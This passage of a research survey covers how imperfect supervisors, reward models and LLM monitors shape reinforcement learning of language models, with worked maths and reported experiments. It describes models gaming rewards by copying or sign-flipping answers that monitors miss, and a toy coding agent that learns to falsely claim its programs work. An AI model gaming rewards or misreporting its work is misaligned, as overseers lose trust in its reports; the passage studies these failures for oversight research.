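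TRACE can detect both cheats because a model that copies a number or adds a minus sign can earn the reward long before it finishes reasoning. Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with monitors, which were language models that read the reasoning. They used the F1 score, which is 1 when a detector flags every cheat and nothing else. For a three-billion-parameter model trained on problems that gave away the answer, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 in maths, and a 72-billion-parameter monitor scored about 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored 0.6, and a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored less than 0.1. Both monitors were more than ten times the size of the model they were checking, but they still missed cheating that left little evidence in the text.

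TRACE doesn't require a supervisor that can do the task, or even the right answer, because it uses the same flawed reward that the model learned to exploit. But it has to run the trained model many times, which a supervisor with only a finished record can't do. It may also wrongly flag a model that has become good enough to reach the answer early, and it will probably miss any cheat that takes as much reasoning as the task. In one of the programming tests, the smallest model learned to cheat without writing any reasoning, so neither TRACE nor the monitor had any reasoning to examine.

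## When a weaker model's preferences remain informative

A supervisor can be wrong often and still give a useful training signal. In the maze test, GPT-4 got 23 of 100 verdicts wrong. If those mistakes were random, its preferences would still favour the better path on average. This only requires the supervisor to accept good attempts more often than bad ones, which means Youden's index is above zero.

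### From verdicts to preferences

Suppose a supervisor judges one good attempt and one bad attempt separately. If it accepts only one, it prefers that one. If it accepts both or neither, it picks one with equal probability. TPR is its true positive rate, FPR is its false positive rate, and J is Youden's index, TPR − FPR.

If the two verdicts are independent, the supervisor accepts the good attempt and rejects the bad one with probability TPR × (1 − FPR). It gives both attempts the same verdict with probability TPR × FPR + (1 − TPR) × (1 − FPR), and the coin then picks the good one half the time. Adding the first probability to half of the second gives

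P(supervisor prefers the good attempt) = (1 + J) / 2

On a balanced test, judging accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, which equals (1 + J) / 2. GPT-4's 77% accuracy on the mazes therefore gives J = 0.54, and a supervisor with that J would prefer the good attempt in 77% of such pairs.

Whether the supervisor is lenient or strict makes no difference here. The two hypothetical supervisors with 77% accuracy would each choose correctly in 57.6% of pairs, choose wrongly in 3.6%, and toss a coin in the other 38.8%. If they reported a tie instead of tossing a coin, about 94% of their remaining preferences would be right. This is a good reason to allow ties, as Klissarov's team did with NetHack.

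The actual accuracy of GPT-4's preferences may have been higher or lower than 77%, because GPT-4 compared both mouse paths in one prompt and often chose based on their order. The formula also doesn't cover pairs in which both paths succeeded or both failed.

### How random mistakes affect the scores

The Bradley-Terry formula turns these preferences into scores. If the supervisor prefers good attempts to bad ones 77% of the time, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(0.77/0.23), or 1.21. For any index, the gap is

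r_good − r_bad = ln((1 + J) / (1 − J))

This is positive whenever J is positive. Random mistakes therefore shrink the gap, but the reward model still gives good attempts the higher score.

Learning from noisy preferences takes more labels. If each label is right 77% of the time and the mistakes are independent, a majority of nine labels is right about 96% of the time. With an index of 0.1, each label is right only 55% of the time, and reaching the same reliability takes more than 300 labels. A reward model benefits similarly from training on many similar pairs. But averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, which the supervisor repeats on every attempt of a certain kind.

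### Does noise slow learning or reverse it?

Training uses a supervisor's verdicts thousands of times, so even rare mistakes might add up. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when the verdicts serve directly as the reward, without a reward model. It studies group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method in which a model attempts each problem several times. The reward is 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Training then makes attempts with positive results more likely and the rest less likely.

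Good attempts earn TPR on average and bad ones earn FPR, so good attempts are ahead by J. In the simplest version of the analysis, the share of bad attempts, p, changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive while the model produces both good and bad attempts, so J alone decides the direction. If J is above 0, bad attempts die out. If J is 0, the model drifts without systematically improving or getting worse, and if J is below 0, bad attempts take over.

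In this analysis, noise slows learning but doesn't change where the model ends up, as long as J stays positive. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect supervisor. The delay is longer near the end, when doubling the length of training cuts the remaining failures to a quarter with a perfect supervisor, but only to half with one that sometimes rejects good attempts.

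The formula also shows a limit unrelated to noise. If every attempt fails, p is 1 and the rate of change is zero, even with a perfect supervisor, because there are no successes to reward.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python programming problems. A program tested each solution, and the researchers flipped its verdicts at random, at fixed rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on its first try. These are the averages over five runs:

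| Good solutions accepted | Bad solutions accepted | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction matched the prediction every time, and even a slightly negative index almost destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems. The experiment ended after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind, so it doesn't show that noisy training eventually catches up with clean training.

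The two rows with an index of 0.3 differ because the formula divides J by σ. When about 13% of solutions are good, the strict supervisor accepts only 4% of solutions, all of them good, and the lenient one accepts 74%. Rewards vary less under the strict supervisor, so the same J has more than twice the effect. In practice, the strict supervisor's advantage is smaller, because it often accepts none of the eight attempts in a group, and the model learns nothing from a group with identical rewards.

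The analysis assumes that every bad attempt has the same chance of being accepted. It also initially leaves out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. When Rad and colleagues add that penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower positive J generally leaves the model closer to where it began. With the penalty, noise can affect the final result of training as well as its speed.

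### When half the test results are wrong

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) ran similar experiments with a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on short Python problems with three tests each. The model attempted each problem 16 times. With a certain probability, the researchers inverted every test result for all 16 attempts together, turning passes into failures and failures into passes. An inversion rate of 20% means a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, so J is 0.6.

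They then scored the model on 90 other problems, using the correct test results. Its score, roughly the share of tests passed, was 0.487 before training.

| Results inverted | J | Average of each run's best score | Average score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 | 0.806 |
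| 50% | 0.0 | 0.599 | 0.355 |

Inverting up to 30% of the results made little difference, though the uncertainty at 20% allows for a loss of about three percentage points.

At 50% inversion, J is 0 and the test results contain no information about which programs work. Yet the average best score was 0.599, well above the starting score of 0.487. The model could have improved without learning from the test results, because Plesner and colleagues also gave responses without properly marked code a penalty of 0.25, and they never inverted this penalty. A response with code received an average reward of 0.5, however bad the code was, so training still rewarded the model for including code. Before training, the model often reached its length limit before answering, so learning to finish would have raised its score without making it a better programmer.

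Picking each run's best score also makes the result look better, because scores went up and down over many checks and the highest can be above the starting score by luck. The late scores avoid this problem because the researchers took them at two fixed points, and their average was below the starting score. The four runs also varied so much that at least one must have ended above its starting score and at least one below 0.19, which looks more like drift than learning.

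Two supervisors with the same index can also differ in how useful they are. Plesner and colleagues got a final score of 0.883 when they inverted the results for 10% of whole groups, but 0.863 when they inverted 10% of individual attempts. Inverting a whole group makes it push training the wrong way, but most groups still push the right way and mostly cancel this out. Inverting individual attempts scrambles the ranking within a group, so a single bad attempt can stand out as the best of the 16. A real supervisor judges each attempt on its content, so its mistakes are probably more like inverted individual attempts. Most of these comparisons rest on only a few runs.

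### The index can fall during training

J depends on the trained model as well as the supervisor, because the false positive rate depends on which bad attempts the model makes. As the model improves, its mistakes tend to get harder to detect, as Zhou's team found with the 15 judges. Suppose a supervisor accepts 80% of good attempts throughout, while its false positive rate rises from 0.3 to 0.7:

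| | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| False positive rate | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| J | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Good attempt preferred to bad one | 75% | 55% |
| Gap between fitted scores | 1.10 | 0.20 |

A supervisor's false positive rate can rise during training even if the supervisor gets no worse. Suppose it accepts 10% of obvious failures, 90% of subtle ones, and less than 90% of good work. If three quarters of the failures are obvious, its false positive rate is 0.3. Training removes obvious failures faster because the supervisor usually rejects them. Once three quarters of the remaining failures are subtle, the rate is 0.7. Extra labels won't fix this, because the supervisor systematically accepts subtle failures more often than good work.

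Even if the share of good attempts stays at 20%, the share that the supervisor accepts rises from 40% to 72%. A developer who watches only the reward could mistake this increase for progress.

Plesner and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the test results with a language model's guesses about whether each test would pass. With the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 4B as the judge, the trained model's score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871 and ended at 0.869. Both judges accepted over 90% of passing results, but the smaller one was more often wrong when it accepted a result. The model trained with the smaller judge did worse than one trained on test results that were wrong 40% of the time, which suggests that the pattern of a judge's mistakes can matter more than their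 number. However, Plesner and colleagues did only one run per judge, and the judges worked from tests that people had written.

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, found that the false positive rate rose during training. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 16 as 3 × 7 − 5. The judge was a frozen copy of the same model and saw only the final answer.

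The researchers tried four prompts for the judge, and with each one it initially rejected nearly all wrong answers. With three of the prompts, the trained model later found wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the model's true performance suffered. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, the judge kept rejecting wrong answers, and the model improved about as much as one trained with a program checking the answers. They developed that prompt by reducing the judge's false positives, which is hard to do when nobody knows the right verdicts.

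### A judge that scored 42%

Another experiment by Simonds and colleagues provides the most direct training evidence for a weak supervisor. They used the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a contest in which students solve integrals. GPT-4o scored 42% on the exam, while the model to be trained, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from the larger DeepSeek model, scored 50%.

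The researchers trained the model on practice problems drawn from about 9,000 variants that a language model had generated. GPT-4o judged each attempt without seeing a correct answer, and its verdict served as the label. The model's score rose to 67% and was still rising when the researchers stopped because of the cost.

Integration suits a weak supervisor because a judge can check an answer by differentiating it, which follows fixed rules. GPT-4o may therefore have been a much better judge than its 42% score suggests. Simonds and colleagues don't report how accurate its verdicts were in this experiment, so J is unknown. GPT-4o was also weaker only at this task, and it was harder to fool than the small Qwen judge.

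The exam has only 20 problems, so the gain amounts to three or four more correct answers. The experiment also had no control run with random verdicts. One would have been useful because Plesner and colleagues cite work in which Qwen models improved at mathematics after training on incorrect rewards, though they also cite a rebuttal.

In a related experiment, Qwen2.5 7B judged its own answers. Its exam score rose by eight percentage points to 43% and then levelled off. Simonds and colleagues suspect that the frozen judge had become the bottleneck. If so, noise affected how much the model learned as well as how fast, as one would expect if J fell towards zero.

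### Small models that label preferences

A weak supervisor can also learn from human judgments. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained a small model on some human preference labels, had it label more pairs of responses, and trained a larger model on those new labels. The small model had as few as 125 million parameters, yet the larger model sometimes did as well as it did with human labels.

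Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, kept this set-up but gave more weight to the small model's high-confidence labels. They first trained the small model as a reward model on 30% of the human labels. It then scored both responses in each remaining pair and labelled the higher-scoring one as better. Its labels matched the human labels 63% to 69% of the time.

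The weight of each label comes from the Bradley-Terry probability, P, that the chosen response is better:

weight = 2P − 1

This is the earlier formula solved for J, so the weight works like an index for a single pair. A pair with a probability of 77% gets a weight of 0.54, and one at 50% gets no weight. If the small model's confidence is accurate, the weighting removes much of the noise from pairs it can't judge.

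Afzali and colleagues measured how often a separate reward model preferred a model's response after preference training to its response before. For Qwen2.5-7B, this rate averaged 70.6% after training on the weighted labels of a model with half a billion parameters, and 65.1% after training on the full set of human labels.

It would be surprising if labels that agree with people about two thirds of the time were really better than people's own. One possible reason is that the small model learns the preferences human labellers share without reproducing some of their individual mistakes. The weights also favour clear-cut pairs, an advantage the human labels didn't have.

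But the measure may be misleading. Each larger model first learned to imitate the responses its labeller had chosen, and its improvement seems to be measured from that point. Worse choices could lower the starting point and leave more room to improve. In the researchers' test of the older method, the small model agreed with people only 52% to 57% of the time, yet the largest models trained on its labels did about as well on average as those trained on human labels. Either training averaged out a lot of noise, or the measure is not very sensitive to label quality. The results also come from single runs.

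The small model learned its standards from tens of thousands of human judgements. The method can reduce the number of human labels a developer needs, but it doesn't show how to supervise a task that people can't judge.

### Learning from two weak answers

Preferences can be informative even if nobody judges the individual answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) paired answers from a small model with answers from an even smaller one, and labelled the first as better based only on model size. They argue that a stronger model can learn from the difference, or delta, between two answers that are both worse than its own.

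The first test of this used something easy to count, the number of bold headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response before training.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate responses with three headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer three headings to two | 81.1 |
| Prefer two headings to three | 1.1 |
| Prefer one response with three headings to another with three | 6.1 |

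Imitation made the model more like the examples, while training on preferences kept pushing it in one direction, with no stopping point. No training example had more than three headings, but the model trained on preferences made nearly every word a heading. A weak supervisor's preferences can thus take a model past the supervisor's own level, and also further than anyone would want.

In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an eight-billion-parameter model that had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. It averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. After they trained it to prefer answers from the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 over those from the 1.5-billion version, it averaged 63.4. When it was trained instead on the original developers' preference data, in which GPT-4o judged answers from much larger models, it averaged 63.0.

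The larger Qwen model was about as good as Tülu on average, so this pair is not a strict case of learning from weaker models. The pair of 1.5-billion- and half-billion-parameter versions is a clearer case. The better of these averaged 45.8, more than 11 points below Tülu, but training still raised Tülu's average to 59.3.

Labelling by size works because the larger model usually gives the better answer. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of the pairs from the main experiment. Replacing those labels with GPT-4o's own gave an average of 62.9, so the more expensive labels brought no overall benefit.

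Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the idea for a simple kind of classifier, in which each model is a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. A model is more accurate the more closely its arrow lines up with the correct one. Even if two weak teachers' arrows both point mostly in wrong directions, subtracting the less accurate teacher's arrow from the more accurate one's leaves an arrow that points partly in the correct direction. Learning from this difference can improve a student that is already better than both teachers.

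The difference also contains the teachers' errors, which hurt most when they align with the student's own. The proof shows that this rarely happens with randomly chosen teachers, because random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles. Real language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are probably less independent than those of random teachers.

Training on correct preferences can also make a model worse. Tülu got worse when it was trained to prefer answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to answers from the 32-billion or 14-billion version. Geng and colleagues suspect that training made Tülu less likely to produce either answer, including the rejected one, which was much better than what Tülu would have written.

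### Advice instead of a verdict

A supervisor that can't tell which answer is right may still notice something worth checking. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model criticises a stronger model's answer, which the stronger model then revises. The criticism can be as general as pointing out that the answer ignores a condition. If the criticism is wrong, the stronger model may recognise this and ignore it, whereas a wrong verdict is included directly in the reward.

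The researchers first tried this without any training. On 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the strong model got 71.7% right on its first try and the weak one got 40%. After a round of criticism and revision, the strong model got 75% right, a gain of two problems that could easily be luck.

The gain was larger on a benchmark that tests whether a response follows instructions, where another pair of models went from 61.6% to 72.1%. Much of that gain may have come from the chance to revise. The researchers took criticisms that had led the model to replace a correct response with a wrong one and gave them to it on other attempts at the same task. Given 16 attempts per task, the model succeeded at least once on 77.8% of tasks without revision, 88.0% with these bad criticisms, and 90.9% with good ones. Asking the model to revise without criticism would have shown how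 much the criticisms themselves contributed.

On difficult science questions, the quality of the criticisms mattered more. With 16 attempts, the model succeeded on 92.4% of questions when it received good criticisms, 83.3% when it received bad ones, and 83.8% without revision. But the researchers needed the correct answers to select the good criticisms.

Jin and colleagues also need correct answers for training. They train the strong model to produce, without seeing the weak model's criticism, the answer it would give after reading it, and they report that the model improves over successive rounds. They keep a criticism only if it is relevant and useful and the revised answer is correct. The weak model provides the direction for the revision, but an answer key partly determines what the strong model learns from.

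## How the supervisor's errors enter the reward model

Fitting a reward model to preference labels averages out a supervisor's random mistakes, so the better attempts still get higher scores. But if the supervisor picks the worse attempt in most pairs of a certain kind, the reward model learns to score the worse attempt higher in those pairs, because the Bradley-Terry formula is fitted to repeated mistakes in the same way as to correct preferences.

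### A supervisor that believes false claims

In an invented example, a supervisor compares pairs of attempts by a coding agent. In 10% of the pairs, both attempts failed, but one ends by claiming that the program works and the other by admitting that it doesn't. The developer wants the supervisor to prefer the honest report. But the supervisor tends to accept claims of success, as Sun's team suspected of its judges, so it prefers the false claim in 80% of these pairs. It is wrong on only 5% of the other pairs.

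The table shows the results for 1,000 pairs, assuming that the reward model gives all pairs of the same kind the same gap in scores:

| | False-claim pairs | Other pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Pairs the supervisor labels correctly | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Fitted gap in favour of the better attempt | −1.39 | 2.94 | |
| Pairs the reward model ranks correctly | 0 | 900 | 900 |

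The supervisor is 87.5% accurate, but the gap on the false-claim pairs is ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. The false claim gets the higher score, so training will reward it. A supervisor that was only 77% accurate but made its errors at random would have a gap of 1.21 on every pair. With enough labels, its reward model would rank all 1,000 pairs correctly.

In the example, the reward model is also more accurate overall than the supervisor, at 90%, even though it always prefers the false claim and the supervisor prefers it only 80% of the time. The reward model doesn't reproduce the supervisor's occasional errors on ordinary pairs, but it also doesn't reproduce the 20 correct labels on false-claim pairs. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would see an improvement.

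Collecting more labels doesn't help. If each label is right 20% of the time, a majority vote of nine independent labels is right about 2% of the time. Weighting labels by confidence, as Afzali's team did, doesn't solve the problem either. If the supervisor gives the false claim an 80% chance of being better, the wrong label still gets a weight of 0.6.

The mistake can enter the reward model only if that model has access to the agent's closing report. Without the report, the reward model would compare two failed attempts and probably give them similar scores.

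### A stronger model trained on weaker labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied how much a strong model can improve on a weak supervisor's labels. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems much more capable than themselves, and used small language models to stand in for the people.

The researchers trained a small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for how well the student could do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

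PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap, so its PGR is 50%. In the false-claim example, with a ceiling of 100%, the reward model recovers 20% of the gap even though it gets every false-claim pair wrong. A positive PGR therefore doesn't show that the student has corrected any particular kind of mistake.

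Burns and colleagues expected the student to do better than its labels because a large model has already learned a lot in pretraining, so the labels may only need to indicate what the task is. They tested this with models from the GPT-4 family. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Often above 50% for the largest students |
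| Choosing the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some pairs close in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Reward modelling, the last task, had the weakest results. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably work poorly for superhuman models without improvements. They don't know why reward modelling went so much worse than the language questions.

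The researchers increased the share of the gap recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student to write the responses in the dataset, without indicating which ones people preferred. Also stopping training at the best point brought the total to 30% or 40%, but finding that point required correct labels. They measured only how accurately the reward models predicted preferences, and did not use them to train another model.

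One objection is that the large models had probably read similar questions, with answers, before the experiment. Burns and colleagues therefore tested image models that had learned from pictures without labels. AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, supervised a student that reached 64.2%. The ceiling was 74.9%, so the student recovered about 42% of the gap on a task whose answers it had never seen.

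### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

A student that always agreed with its supervisor would recover none of the gap. In the experiment, the students' rate of agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy, so the students must have copied some of the mistakes.

When the student was much larger than the supervisor, it copied the supervisor's errors more as training went on. Its accuracy often rose and then fell, even before it had seen every example once. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training the student for too long, based on theory. It finds that the supervisor must be both accurate on new examples and well calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is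 right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they could have memorised more of them. Burns and colleagues suspect that models have trouble reproducing the mistakes of smaller models. This is encouraging when a language model supervises a stronger one, but less so when humans supervise, because a model that has read a lot of human writing may find human mistakes easy to predict.

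To see what happens when copying is easy, the researchers added a sentence to each question stating whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

They also compared sets of labels with the same number of mistakes in different places. When the mistakes were random, the student often kept improving throughout training. When all the mistakes were on the longest questions, the student quickly learned to reproduce them. The mistakes of a supervisor that believes false claims are more like those in the second set, because a claim of success is easy to recognise in the text.

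One remedy is a confidence loss, which trains the student to be confident in its own predictions even when they contradict the labels. On the language questions, it raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student. The research group EleutherAI later tested several methods and found possible signs of consistent improvement only with a version of this loss.

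The confidence loss helps when the student's prediction is more accurate than the supervisor's label. If the student also tends to treat claims of success as actual success, making it more confident would strengthen that error.

### Which mistakes get through

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) explains mathematically why two supervisors with the same accuracy can produce students of very different quality. The student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest.

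Suppose a reward model scores essays using only their length and spelling. If the supervisor overrates long essays, the reward model can learn to overrate them too. If the supervisor overrates essays about dogs, and these are similar to other essays in length and spelling, the mistake averages out because the reward model has no way to favour them. However, the reward model also can't learn to reward a good argument, so a reward model that filters out errors may filter out useful information as well.

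Li and Cai measure error as the average squared difference between a prediction and the truth. In the simplest version of their analysis, the student's error is the sum of two parts:

student's error = truth it cannot represent + supervisor's error it can represent

In one example, two sets of supervisors each have an average error of 5. In each set, the error consists of a part of size 4 and a part of size 1, and the student can represent only one of these parts.

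| | Large part filtered out | Large part inherited |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' average error | 5 | 5 |
| Truth the student cannot represent | 2 | 2 |
| Error the student inherits | 1 | 4 |
| Student's average error | 3 | 6 |

The student is better than its supervisors in one case and worse in the other. Choosing the most accurate supervisor can therefore be a mistake if it makes the kind of errors that the student will copy. Li and Cai show that the same problem arises when deciding how much weight to give each of several supervisors.

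A large language model may filter out some patterns in a text even though it can represent almost any of them, because it may not learn them all from a limited amount of training. The theory also covers students that stop training early and so learn some patterns only partly. This fits the finding by Burns and colleagues that students copied easily learned mistakes and resisted random ones.

### What a few trusted labels add

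Suppose the supervisor's labels depend partly on a feature that the student can't use, so the student drops that part of the labels. This removes a mistake if that part was wrong, but loses something useful if it was right. A developer who doesn't know any correct answers can't tell which has happened, because the examples, the supervisor's labels and the student's predictions are the same in both cases.

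Li and Cai construct a pair of such cases with identical unlabelled data. Training on one supervisor's labels increases the error by 1 in one case and reduces it by 3 in the other. Any method that uses only the unlabelled data, however much of it there is, must give the wrong answer at least half the time in one of them.

Comparing several supervisors can expose some of their errors, because when they disagree at least one of them is wrong, but it can't expose a mistake they all share.

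Trusted labels, which Li and Cai call anchors, can fill in the missing information. The developer needs fewer of them than it would take to teach the student the whole task. To choose the best weights for three supervisors, for instance, the developer has to estimate at most two unknown quantities, however large the student is. Doubling the number of trusted labels then halves the expected loss from imperfect weights.

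In simulations, Li and Cai also measured how many trusted labels it takes to tell whether students will do better than their supervisors. About 100 labels were enough for either 2 or 256 comparisons when all the comparisons depended on the same unknown quantity. When each comparison depended on a separate quantity, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for 2 comparisons to 749 for 256.

In the false-claim example, a random sample of 100 pairs would contain about ten false-claim pairs. The supervisor would be wrong on about eight of these and on four or five of the other 90. Someone who checked all 100 labels and read the mistakes would probably notice the pattern. They would have to run the programs to see which ones work, but they wouldn't have to repair any.

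Random checks are much less useful for finding rare mistakes. If only one pair in 1,000 contained a false claim, a random sample of 100 pairs would contain none about 90% of the time. Searching for claims of success and checking those would then make more sense.

The theory has limits that matter for language models. It assumes squared error, but the Bradley-Terry loss is logarithmic. It also assumes a linear student, which can reweight fixed features but can't form new ones, whereas fine-tuning a language model usually changes the features too. It requires all the supervisors to share the same student and training settings. Li and Cai tested the theory only on simulated data, so the label counts are not estimates for a real reward model.

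### Reward models on unfamiliar preferences

A reward model may also fail because it has to score attempts unlike those in its training data. Le and colleagues, who trained larger models on the preferences of smaller ones, tested for this with six preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The datasets within each group differed in their prompts, response styles and labelling instructions.

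For each dataset, the researchers trained a small supervisor on half of the examples with their original labels and had it label the other half. They trained a larger model on the supervisor's labels, then tested it on new pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from the other two datasets in the group. They used Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 1.7 and 8 billion.

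On the familiar dataset, the larger model's accuracy averaged only 1.01 percentage points below the ceiling. On the unfamiliar ones, the shortfall was 6.37 points, of which Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 to the weak supervisor's labels. The other five points or so came from the change of dataset, since they remained even when the larger model learned from the original labels. Weak supervision therefore lowered accuracy by about one point on both familiar and unfamiliar preferences.

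However, the published scores imply that these supervisors were at most about five points below the ceiling on their own datasets, and less than one point below in several cases. In one case, the gap was so small that a method that beat the supervisor by little more than a point had a PGR of over 1,500%. A supervisor further below the ceiling might do more damage.

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset replaces some of the larger model's general knowledge with features specific to that dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR (unrelated to Li and Cai's anchors), adds a penalty when the model's internal activations move too far from their original values. The penalty reduced the average shortfall on unfamiliar datasets from 6.37 to 5.45 points and eliminated the shortfall on familiar ones.

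ANCHOR did not work for every combination. A Qwen model trained on one helpfulness dataset was still 2.61 points less accurate than its supervisor on another. The datasets differ in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the failures. The results suggest testing a reward model on the kinds of attempts it will later score, since good results on the original pairs may not carry over.

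### Supervisors that make the same mistakes

One way to catch a supervisor's mistakes is to use several supervisors. Suppose two supervisors each give the wrong verdict on 10% of attempts. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only 1% of attempts, and they will disagree on 18%, which a person can check. If they share half their mistakes, both will be wrong on 5%. They will disagree less often, so the person will have less to check but will miss five times as many mistakes.

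Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Counting how often two models agree is misleading, because accurate models agree often simply by being right. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. A measure that corrects for this is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

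If the two models matched on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Independent models score 0. The researchers refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for how much probability each model gives each option.

One study measured how similar the mistakes of 130 models were on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. It compared each model only with similarly accurate models from other developers, so that similarities between one company's models would not count. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

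Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge answers by 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). Excluding a model from judging its own work is therefore not enough to remove this bias.

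A student also seems to learn less from a weak supervisor when the two make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 tasks, and found a correlation of −0.85 between the similarity of the two models' mistakes and the student's gain. The correlation fell to −0.35 after adjusting for differences in accuracy between the two models.

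The researchers then compared a student trained on the supervisor's labels with the same student trained on correct labels. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but the student trained on correct labels got right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time. On questions that the supervisor got right but the student trained on correct labels got wrong, it was right 42.2% of the time. So it resisted many of the supervisor's mistakes and also picked up some knowledge that it would not have gained from correct labels alone, which means a supervisor that knows less overall can still be useful if it knows different things.

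This suggests choosing a supervisor partly for how its mistakes differ from those of the model it judges. But the results are correlations, and nobody knows how to make one model's mistakes less similar to another's without also changing its abilities. The tests of overlap used multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how models judge long records of an agent's work. They also compared models of similar accuracy, so they don't show whether a weak supervisor shares the mistakes of a much stronger model.

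Most supervisors can be wrong at once, even if their mistakes are independent, when each is usually wrong about the same kind of attempt. If three supervisors each independently prefer a false claim 80% of the time, a majority will prefer it about 90% of the time. Adding a supervisor helps in these cases only if it is less likely to make this mistake, for instance because it can see the program's test results.

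## What the trained model learns from the supervisor's errors

A reward model fitted to the supervisor's judgments repeats the supervisor's mistakes in its scores, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring attempts more common. A behaviour that the supervisor wrongly accepts may at first appear in one attempt out of 100, too rarely to matter much. But each reward makes it a little more likely, so it can become the model's usual behaviour.

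Suppose a coding agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts, fails openly in 79%, and falsely claims that the program works in the other 1%. The supervisor accepts 60% of the successes, 10% of the open failures and 90% of the false claims. In each round of training, the agent learns to imitate the accepted attempts. The new share of each kind of attempt is its old share times its acceptance rate, scaled so that the three shares add up to 100%.

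| Rounds of training | Successes | Open failures | False claims | Attempts the supervisor accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 79% | 1% | 21% |
| 1 | 58% | 38% | 4% | 42% |
| 3 | 84% | 2% | 14% | 63% |
| 5 | 72% | under 1% | 28% | 68% |
| 8 | 44% | under 1% | 56% | 77% |
| 10 | 26% | under 1% | 74% | 82% |

The agent improves for three rounds and then gets worse, while the supervisor accepts more of its work each round. Youden's index drops from 0.49 to below zero in the first three rounds even though the supervisor's standards stay the same, the same pattern as in the earlier example of obvious and subtle failures.

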